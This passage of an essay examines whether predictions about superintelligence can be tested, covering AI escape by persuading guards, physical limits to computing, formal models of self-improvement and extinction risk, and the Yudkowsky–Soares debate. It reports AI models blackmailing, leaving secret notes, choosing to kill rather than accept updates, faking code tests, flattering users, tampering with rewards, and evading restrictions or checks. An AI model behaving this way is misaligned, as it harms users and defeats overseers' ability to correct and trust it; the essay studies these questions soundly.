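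If an AI failed a test of persuasion, someone who believes that a superintelligence would have unlimited powers of persuasion could correctly reply that this AI was not a superintelligence. The result is evidence about superintelligence only if people agree beforehand on how the test relates to that claim. They might agree, for example, that unlimited persuasion becomes less likely if AI gets much better at other tasks but hardly improves at persuasion.

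The rewriting may also have removed the part that worried people most. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus needs to persuade only one member of the team. If an AI had a 5 per cent chance of persuading each of ten guards, and their decisions were independent, its chance of persuading at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. An AI could therefore fail the 60 per cent test badly and still be dangerous. A better test of escape risk would use groups of guards and count how often at least one of them gives in.

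### How much vagueness is unavoidable

Nielsen gives three reasons why people who warn about superintelligence cannot always be specific. The most convincing argument for a danger would be a detailed description of how to cause it, but publishing one would make the danger worse. He therefore thinks people should be glad that such warnings are vague. A convincing warning might also lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. And if people can describe a plan in full, carrying it out doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

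Nielsen later gave an example that supports the first reason. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, said that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Even this hint, published in a book, led at least two people to work out plausible designs. But another of Nielsen's examples shows that people can be specific about a danger without publishing instructions. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. They came to fear that immune systems would not recognise such bacteria, so they explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work.

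A forecast meant as a warning is hard to test, because if the disaster does not happen, the person who predicted it can always say that the warning worked. They can avoid this by making a forecast that applies only if people ignore the warning, such as "if developers do not adopt this safeguard by 2028, this kind of accident will happen by 2030".

The third reason is the strongest, but it only excuses vagueness about methods. As with Deep Blue's moves, a person who cannot explain how a superintelligence would escape can still say what it would escape from, how soon and how often. Nielsen thinks a superintelligence would bring a "wildcard factor", because it might do something decisive that nobody can foresee. If so, forecasters should also be less confident about the outcome.

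### Direction, speed and scale

Some claims are vague because they combine several predictions. Williams describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. He argues that each prediction combines a view about the direction of AI progress with a view about its speed and scale.

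Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks that even their best arguments count only against the speed and scale of the predicted change. AI may improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, its abilities may be more uneven, and the world may change more gradually. None of this shows that the enthusiasts are wrong about AI's direction, which he considers very important in itself.

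Separating direction from speed helps to show where people disagree. Brooks expects superintelligence, if it ever comes, to arrive gradually, so he and Tegmark disagree mainly about speed. Such arguments can go on for so long because enthusiasts cite faster progress as evidence for the whole view, when it may support only the direction, and sceptics reject the whole view over a missed deadline that may count only against the speed.

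A claim about direction alone is much harder to refute than a forecast of speed or scale. "AI will do a growing share of AI research" is compatible with a rise from 26 per cent to 30 over twenty years, and with a rise to 100 per cent by next summer. A forecaster who predicted that progress would become ten times as fast, and then saw it become 10 per cent faster, could still claim to have been right about the direction. By Popper's standard, forecasts of speed and scale are better because they rule out more outcomes.

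People need specific claims for most decisions. A government that expects AI to transform the economy over fifty years can rely on schools and courts to adapt as they usually do. If it expects the same change within five, it has to decide now what to do about jobs, weapons and the companies that build AI. Knowing only that the change is coming is a good reason to start preparing, but the government also needs to know how soon to tell which of these situations it is in.

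## Evidence from theory: physical limits and formal models

People can have good evidence for a claim they cannot check directly if it follows from a theory that has passed other tests. Nobody can look inside a black hole and report back, but physicists have definite views about what is in there because general relativity describes both the inside and the outside, and its predictions about the outside have come true. A tested theory of intelligence could support claims about superintelligence in the same way.

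### Tegmark's argument from cosmology

Tegmark used this kind of argument long before *Life 3.0* to defend the existence of parallel universes. *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) starts from the fact that light has had only about 14 billion years to reach us, so we cannot see past a certain distance. If space is infinite and matter fills it fairly evenly, everything that can happen does happen somewhere. An exact copy of you would exist, and its distance in metres would be roughly a one followed by 10²⁹ zeros.

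A theory is falsifiable if people can test at least one of its predictions, even if they can't test them all. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark, 2007) uses this point to defend claims about parallel universes, which seem untestable, by describing such universes as "not a theory, but a prediction of certain theories".

| Theory | A prediction that people have tested | A prediction that they cannot test |
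|---|---|---|
| General relativity | Starlight bends near the sun | Space continues inside a black hole |
| Inflation, a rapid stretching of the early universe | Space has almost no curvature | Infinitely many regions lie beyond our view |

The argument is sound but limited, because a theory can be falsifiable without its tests supporting everything it implies. Suppose someone added to general relativity the claim that a dragon lives inside every black hole. The combined theory would be falsifiable, since Eddington's photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it, but the photographs are no evidence for the dragon. A successful test supports a claim about something out of reach only if the claim follows from the part of the theory that passed. The claim that a person has a distant copy is a doubtful case, because it depends on space being infinite, and measurements are also compatible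 with a space that is finite but extremely large.

We also need reason to trust the theory first. *Concluding Perspective* takes parallel universes seriously only if the theory behind them has been "battle tested" on things we can observe. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark adds his own hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. This hypothesis has no record of successful predictions like general relativity's.

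A theory that implies everything happens somewhere is also hard to test. *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories* describes the common objection that such a theory can "explain" any observation and so predicts nothing. Tegmark accepts that the theory must also give the probability of each observation. Cosmologists rejected one model of the universe at 99.9 per cent confidence because, if it were true, fewer than one region in a thousand would look like ours. Nobody knows how to calculate such probabilities for some multiverse theories, and physicists call this the measure problem. The claim that a superintelligence might do anything has the same fault, since it fits every outcome until someone says which ones are likely.

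No theory of intelligence yet has the role that general relativity has for black holes. The theory of computation supports the claim that machines can think, as Tegmark argues in *Life 3.0*, but we can't use it to predict what a particular machine will be able to do. The closest candidates are scaling laws, which relate a language model's errors in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used. Researchers have made successful predictions with these laws, but they are curves fitted to past results, and they only predict error rates, which are loosely connected to whether a model can run a laboratory or deceive a guard.

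### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to assess a claim that nobody could safely test, and they had a good theory to do it with. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, Arthur Compton worried at one point that the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse:

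¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit suited to the energy of single nuclei. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Wellerstein thinks its reasoning is probably similar to what the physicists used before the test, though he isn't certain it is exactly the same.

They compared two rates. Hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion. It loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so they calculated a safety factor:

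safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

The physics of the radiation was well known, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists therefore chose assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger, such as that nuclei would react practically whenever they touched. They still concluded that the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", in a summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

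The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. The margin was not large, but no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be more than 100 metres across, or the energetic particles would escape before heating the air. Heating that much air would take more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, even if all of it burned, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Electrons in a region that large would also lose extra energy by colliding with light, which would make ignition harder.

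The paper still ends by mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it recommends further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could burn as they are. If the oceans had twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite them.

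A calculation like this can be convincing without a direct test because it relies on laws that people have tested elsewhere, and because its authors replaced each missing number with one that made a catastrophe more likely. It can still contain a mistake. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that anyone who relies on such a calculation should allow for this:

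P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand is flawed, and in those cases the true risk is one in a hundred. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the chance that the calculation is flawed.

### Alchemy and the theory of mind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", after the Manhattan Project physicists' calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski says the two cases are very different. He says the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were "straightforward and fairly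 well understood", but he compares our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy.

Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because people can build elaborate arguments about it that no experiment can currently check. He compares our understanding of minds to alchemy. Alchemists did careful experiments, kept notebooks and correctly believed that matter consists of tiny pieces. But they could not weigh gases precisely enough to discover that a reaction's products weigh as much as its ingredients, and they greatly overestimated the importance of mercury. He expects that we are making similar mistakes about minds and don't know which of our ideas are wrong.

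In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater nuclear test might ignite the sea, and he wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of that looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Nuclear physicists could answer him with a calculation, based on the laws of physics, showing that the danger was absent. There are no comparable laws of intelligence, so nobody, including AI companies, can offer the public an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

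Cegłowski's own reassurances have the same weakness. He suggests that a complex mind would probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paper clips might write poems about them instead of destroying the world to make more. If we understand minds as poorly as alchemists understood matter, his suggestion is also a guess.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

Theory is much more informative about hardware, because computers obey known physical laws whatever program they run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd argues that we can work out a great deal about the limits of future computers from a few constants of nature, such as the speed of light. He is answering an objection very like Brooks's, that looking for these limits may seem futile because we don't know how people will build computers even ten years from now.

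One limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules as heat. The minimum energy is

E = *k* × *T* × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this gives 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

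By NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre using its Vera Rubin chips performs 2 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, or about 17 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The room for improvement is smaller than that factor, since a single operation erases many bits and a reliable switch needs more than the minimum energy.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of ordinary chips. It puts the energy for each reliable switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the number of switches in a four-bit operation between 30 and 3,000. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives a range of about 10⁻¹⁸ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. With the energy lost in wires and leakage currents included, the paper's central estimate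 is a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. Efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold improvement takes about 21 years. The estimate therefore gives a testable prediction that ordinary chips should stop becoming more efficient around the middle of the 2040s.

Even a limit derived from physics is only as reliable as its assumptions. Landauer's minimum energy applies only when a computer loses information. The mathematician John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must use at least this much energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without losing information. Ho and colleagues exclude such reversible computers from their estimate.

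### The fastest possible computer

Lloyd's limit on speed has no such loophole, because it applies to every change from one distinguishable state to another. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least a time of πħ/2*E* to make such a change, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. It can therefore perform at most

2*E* / πħ

operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't help, since each of them gets a smaller share of the energy and slows down in proportion. A kilogram of matter contains *mc*² ≈ 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so if a one-kilogram computer could use all of it, its maximum rate would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

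*Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the fastest machine on the November 2026 list performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 2.5 × 10³² times as fast. The units differ slightly because each of LineShine's calculations consists of many elementary operations, but even a factor of 10,000 would hardly affect the comparison. If the fastest computers doubled their speed every two years, they would take more than two centuries to match Lloyd's computer. Lloyd warns that engineers may never come close, because they would have to control matter in which all the mass had become usable energy.

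These limits refute the claim that a superintelligence could have unlimited power. For example, a code with a 256-bit key has about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Even if checking each key took a single operation, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need almost 500 million times the present age of the universe to test them all.

But a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at the same limit, would finish in about 36 seconds. Physics therefore rules out unlimited computing power but allows machines so much faster than ours that the limit doesn't affect most arguments about superintelligence. We also can't work out from the limit how many operations a given achievement requires. A clever program on a slow computer might find a mathematical weakness in the code and avoid the search.

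### Exploratory engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler used the term exploratory engineering for the study of systems that known physical laws allow but that nobody can build yet. Lloyd's computer is an extreme example. A more practical one is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 published the equation that governs every rocket:

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed)

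Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses on the way up. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. By Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation, the starting mass must then be about 8.5 times the final mass, so roughly 88 per cent of the rocket has to be fuel and oxygen. That is difficult but possible. Tsiolkovsky's readers could have worked this out half a century before anyone reached orbit, though they could not have used the equation to predict when it would happen or who would pay for it.

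In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard proposed using theory to study future AI. Researchers can, for example, prove theorems about AIXI, an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, which gives it the best possible score on the intelligence measure that Hutter and Shane Legg proposed. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power. But Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that if a reward-seeking agent of this kind could tamper with its own inputs, it would feed itself the highest reward instead of earning it.

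This is a definite result about an agent far more capable than any person, so it is possible to know something about such agents. But Tsiolkovsky's equation applies to every rocket because every rocket obeys the laws of motion, whereas the theorem applies only to agents that fit its definition. No law of nature determines whether a real superintelligence would resemble AIXI.

Exploratory engineering can also support a modest claim about speed. Cegłowski readily accepts that the brain is ordinary matter and that people could in principle copy it in electronics, and he notes that computers can work tens of thousands of times faster than people. A copied brain running 10,000 times as fast would do a century of thinking in less than four days. But he doubts that this would quickly produce a superintelligence, because a mind also has to learn from the world, which would not speed up with it.

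### Data and the difficulty of self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, developed that objection into a formal argument. He began with Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, in which *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it and *R* is how hard it is to improve:

d*I*/d*t* = *O* / *R*

If the system improves itself, *O* grows as *I* does. If *O* equals *I*, *R* stays at 1 and intelligence starts at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. But improvements may become harder to find once the system has made the easy ones. If *R* also equals *I*, intelligence grows by only 1 in each unit of time and reaches 11 after ten. Benthall says Bostrom overlooked this possibility. Nobody has units for any of the three quantities, so the model cannot be used to judge which case is more realistic.

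Benthall therefore looked at one ability that any superintelligence would need, making predictions. He represented it with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

A system could improve its predictions in four ways, and he argued that rewriting its own software helps with each only up to a point.

| What the system could improve | The obstacle |
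|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | Nothing can be more accurate than a perfect calculation |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware sets a maximum |
| Its initial beliefs, P(*H*) | They don't come from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose better ones |
| Its data | It has to collect them from the world |

Benthall is right that thinking cannot replace observation. Even an extremely intelligent machine couldn't work out which of two untested drugs works if everything it knew fitted both equally well. But a limit matters only to a system near it, and he doesn't show that AI is. Exact calculation with Bayes' rule is far too slow for most real problems, so there may be enormous room for better approximations. Existing data may also go much further, since a child learns to speak from millions of words while large language models learn from trillions.

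In some fields a system can also make its own data. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing against itself because its programmers could give it the exact rules. Nobody has such rules for cells or politics, so Benthall's argument is stronger there. He also considers a system that improves itself without outside help, whereas an AI company can buy more chips and pay for experiments. He calls the paper a refutation of Bostrom in its subtitle, but admits in the text that this is "not a decisive argument".

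More recent models have made the same disagreement more precise. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes AI research with two numbers, the returns to research labour and the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Let ε be the first minus the second. In the simplest version, without the random events that the paper adds, AI capability *A* follows

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 + ε)

Capability grows exponentially if ε is zero and more slowly if ε is negative. If ε is positive and *A* starts at 1, capability becomes infinite after a time of 1/ε. With ε = 0.39, a value the paper uses, that takes 2.6 units of time, and with ε = 0.05 it takes 20. Infinite computing power is physically impossible, so the equation must stop being true before then. At most it can show that growth would be very fast until something outside the model slowed it down.

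The model does not determine whether ε is positive. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has a similar gap. Unlike scaling laws, it includes a function that relates lower error to greater capability, but its exponents are "operational only if supported by data". Researchers have to estimate such numbers by measuring how much AI speeds up its own development.

### A risk that science may be unable to see

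Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what a formal model would need to assess the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test results may get better results without educating children any better. The paper examines a much stronger hypothesis, that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme", would wipe out humanity, but takes no position on whether it is true.

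They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. Neither knows enough physics to predict the flight accurately. But a much cruder model could still test Bob's argument, as long as it includes the rocket's direction, the Moon's motion and the travel time. A model with a stationary Moon can't test the argument, however precise it is.

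The argument for extinction that they test has four steps. First, people will specify an AI's goal imperfectly, because words like "happiness" are hard to define exactly. Second, an AI with the wrong goal will have reasons to take things apart for resources. Third, if it takes enough apart, everyone will die, because people depend on their surroundings. Fourth, restrictions will not stop a sufficiently powerful AI. They use these steps to derive conditions that an informative model has to meet, and they add two general conditions.

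| Condition | An example that fails it |
|---|---|
| What people care about must not be a basic element of the model | An AI with two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything | An online meeting space full of objects that do nothing |
| Some outcomes must represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which boats can only crash |
| The AI must have at least one realistic way around restrictions | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |
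| The model's designers must have tried to represent reality | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| Experts must be able to find nearly the best strategy and prove that it is | The real world |

A robot that must stay inside a chalk circle illustrates the four ways around a restriction. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot that nobody has told to stay inside, rub out the chalk, or do something that its designers never thought of. A model must allow at least one of these, so it needs people who respond flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions that are physical parts of the world, or features that the designers don't know about.

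The last condition in the table requires a model to be simple enough to solve, but each of the other conditions makes it more complicated. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suspect that no manageable model will satisfy them all. A direct experiment would mean building a very powerful AI, which would cause the disaster if the hypothesis is true. They conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods" whether or not the risk is real.

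*The Singularity Has a Distribution* shows what a model must leave out to be simple enough to solve. In one example, developers move more and more AI labour from making AI capable to overseeing it, just enough to prevent an explosion. Oversight still falls behind, and its ratio to capability is below 1 per cent by the time capability has grown 22,000-fold. But the model represents each as a single number, and the paper warns that treating their ratio as a measure of safety is an assumption. The model contains no people and nothing that an AI could dismantle, so we cannot use it to predict whether anyone would die.

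Kovarik and colleagues say that a good model might be exceedingly difficult to find, but they have not proved that one is impossible. The atmospheric calculation suggests a way around part of the difficulty. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used a simplified model of burning air that exaggerated the danger, so a reassuring answer could be trusted even though the model was inaccurate. Someone might similarly show that an AI is safe by assuming that it is better at escaping than it could possibly be. This would require an upper limit on what the AI could do, and Lloyd's limit is far too high to help.

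The hypothesis is also hard to refute as worded. It concerns goals that an AI pursues "to the extreme", so if a powerful AI did no harm, a defender could say that it had not been powerful enough. The ​words "virtually any" also allow for exceptions. They acknowledge that the hypothesis implies extinction only if an AI can optimise without limit, which may be impossible. A version that specified how much optimisation is dangerous would be more useful, but they deliberately leave that for later work.

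They also suggest dividing the question into parts that people can study separately with simpler models. Researchers can learn whether an AI pursues a badly specified goal in ways its designers did not intend, or tries to get around restrictions that interfere with that goal, even if the AI is not capable of causing extinction.

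## Evidence from experiments on existing AI systems

An experiment on existing AI can test a claim about superintelligence only if the claim also implies something about existing AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the best-known recent warning, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), fails this requirement. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future superintelligent AI will do. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and wrote the essay to answer critics who say their work will destroy the world.

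### The theory behind the book

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Building one that left people alive would refute the claim, but nobody can safely run that test.

Barnett and colleagues agree that demanding evidence from an actual hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. They ask that the prediction follow from a theory that has passed tests on existing systems. Tegmark applies the same standard to parallel universes.

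Yudkowsky and Soares explain their theory by comparing AI training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that its answers score better. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to produce drives that accompany high scores during training but lead to different results once the AI has more power.

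Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a bad comparison for AI training because it can only change genes, which contain nothing that a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network. They prefer to compare training with upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers control the network's connections only through a simple scoring rule, so their control may be cruder than it sounds. Neither analogy can settle how closely training determines what an AI pursues, so the question needs experiments.

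Yudkowsky has answered earlier complaints of this kind by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is (1/2)⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. But physicists trust this figure because they have watched many such atoms decay. People who can predict an endpoint can also usually predict something along the way. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month.

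### Six cases of bad behaviour

The closest thing to experimental evidence for the book is in its online appendix, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases there that they say look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts and not at all like what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. They develop only the example involving Hitler, who they point out was a real person, but the other cases are also easy to read as either alien or human.

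| Case | As an alien drive | As a human-like drive |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail and left itself secret notes | It pursued a goal that nobody had intended | Cornered people sometimes do the same |
| In a hypothetical scenario, nine of ten models chose to kill a person rather than accept an update | It valued its present goals above a life | People kill to protect themselves |
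| Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked tests of its computer code | It pursued passing tests, not working code | Students cheat in exams |
| Grok called itself "MechaHitler" | A small change exposed unstable drives | It copied extremists in its training data |
| ChatGPT began to flatter users after an update | It pursued signs of approval | Courtiers flatter kings |
| Chatbots encouraged delusions and suicide | It pursued a certain kind of conversation, whatever the harm | Cult leaders do this |

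Both readings fit because neither group stated beforehand what its theory ruled out. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done. Developers do not intend bad behaviour, so almost any instance of it will look like the result of an unintended drive.

Some of the cases would not have surprised anyone who knew the field. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Exploiting a badly designed reward was therefore a familiar problem before Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI, and its appearance in Claude is not a novel prediction of his theory.

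The six cases can still be cited as evidence for the alien-drives theory, but only by someone who accepts that a clean record in the same kind of test would have been evidence against it. If, for example, testers have a 95 per cent chance of finding worrying behaviour in unusual situations under the alien-drives theory, and a 50 per cent chance under the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, then finding such behaviour favours the alien-drives theory by 0.95 / 0.5, or about 2 to 1. Finding none would count against it by 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 to 1.

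Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour in ordinary conversation because they would expect it both from a helpful AI and from one with stranger drives. They say that edge cases distinguish the two. One supporter of their book went further in an online discussion and listed results that would change the supporter's own expectations, such as models that almost never encourage psychosis, delete a user's code or lie in their written reasoning. This is close to Popper's demand for falsifiable predictions, although the supporter added that even these results would probably not change their overall view.

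### What would separate the two readings

A useful test needs a situation in which human-like and alien drives lead to different behaviour. For example, a person who flatters usually wants something from someone, but an AI that had merely acquired a drive for signs of approval might be just as satisfied with an automatic stream of thank-you messages. Researchers could let a model choose, many times and in many wordings, between that stream and a conversation with a person who needs help. If it kept choosing the stream, the comparison with a human flatterer would explain its behaviour poorly, whereas a preference for the person would be harder to explain by an alien drive.

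Some observed AI behavior already fits human drives less well than the six cases do. S.K., who published a point-by-point defence of the book, mentions a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. But people picked these examples because they were odd, and nobody counted how often the same models behaved like a sensible person.

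Superintelligence could still be dangerous even if the human-like reading were clearly correct. S.K. argues that if AIs had human drives, aligning them (making what they pursue match what their designers or users intend) could be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay likewise called the word "alien" a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. Barnett and colleagues partly answer this by saying that people who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. That is reasonable for AIs that resemble decent people, but the six cases don't show such behavior.

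### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experiments cannot show that a superintelligence is safe, because developers can test their methods only before AI becomes able to kill everyone, but the methods have to work after that point.

Their example imagines that you are thinking of making a colleague named Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can overpower him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that cannot take over has little to gain from trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do if it could.

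The argument has the form of a prediction with an auxiliary assumption. Let *R* be the result that a method works on a weak AI, and let *C* be the assumption that whatever made it work stays the same as the AI becomes superintelligent. Then

(*R* ∧ *C*) → the method works on the superintelligence

Experiments can establish results about existing AI systems, but fully establishing a claim about superintelligence would require a superintelligence to test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which passed many tests but fails at speeds close to that of light. Almost the only warnings were a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

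They are right that *C* needs its own support, but a change of circumstances does not always matter. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The argument also limits their own inferences. They write in the appendix that it would be a mistake to be confident that lessons from language models will carry over to superintelligence, since AIs may rewrite themselves or a breakthrough may produce a new kind of AI. If so, the six cases may not carry over either. That would leave their theoretical claim that most goals an AI could have would end badly for people, which observations of today's chatbots do little to support.

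Barnett and colleagues think this kind of reasoning could make anyone look sinister. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but it is silly to suspect a plot without specific evidence. This presumption is reasonable for coworkers because we know a lot about people, including that very few are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge of minds produced by gradient descent. Still, anyone who suspects a plot has the burden of saying what evidence of it would look like.

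Barnett and colleagues also say that AIs rarely if ever get caught plotting to kill everyone, though the book's theory would "most naturally predict" such plots. S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by killing them. This is a fair reply, but the theory then makes no prediction about plotting until someone specifies how capable an AI must be before it would start to plot.

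### Intermediate stages

The critics' main answer is that there may be no sharp line between AIs weak enough to study and AIs too powerful to stop. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, in which an AI can sometimes resist control and people can see the problem and correct it. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them and finding and fixing their faults. Kraus also finds it unclear why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp line.

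Checking safety methods at intermediate stages of AI capability could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that each time an AI's capability doubles, there is a 5 per cent chance that the existing safety methods stop working. Over ten doublings with no chance to check, the probability of failure would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If developers could check and repair the methods after each doubling, and the AI first became dangerous at the tenth, the risk at that point would be only 5 per cent. That is still a terrible risk if the failure kills everyone, and later doublings would add to it.

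The calculation also assumes that failures are visible. A patient AI seeking power would pass every check until it was strong enough to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with imaginary dragons, which behave until they are fully grown and then burn their keepers. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help. A better objection is that perfect patience is unlikely. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of escaping might take it, because it could expect its developers to replace it with a newer model that had other goals. So if AIs do seek power, we should expect some clumsy attempts before a successful one. A long series of increasingly capable AIs that made no such attempts would count against the theory.

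Intermediate stages would also give people outside the laboratories time to react. In the book's story, an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control, starts a plague and takes over the world. Kraus finds it implausible that the makers of such a capable system would do no real safety testing, or that nobody would suspect an AI of causing the plague.

Developers could measure part of *C* today by settling on a safety method for one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next, and recording how often it still worked. Success over several generations would be evidence that methods keep working through ordinary increases in capability. It would provide little evidence about a sudden large increase, which is why the dispute about fast takeoff matters so much here.

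### Do smarter systems behave more coherently?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. This contradicts the usual assumption in warnings about a superintelligence with the wrong goal, which is that it would pursue that goal consistently. If the theory is right, a badly made superintelligence would be more likely to blunder than to carry out a long plan against humanity.

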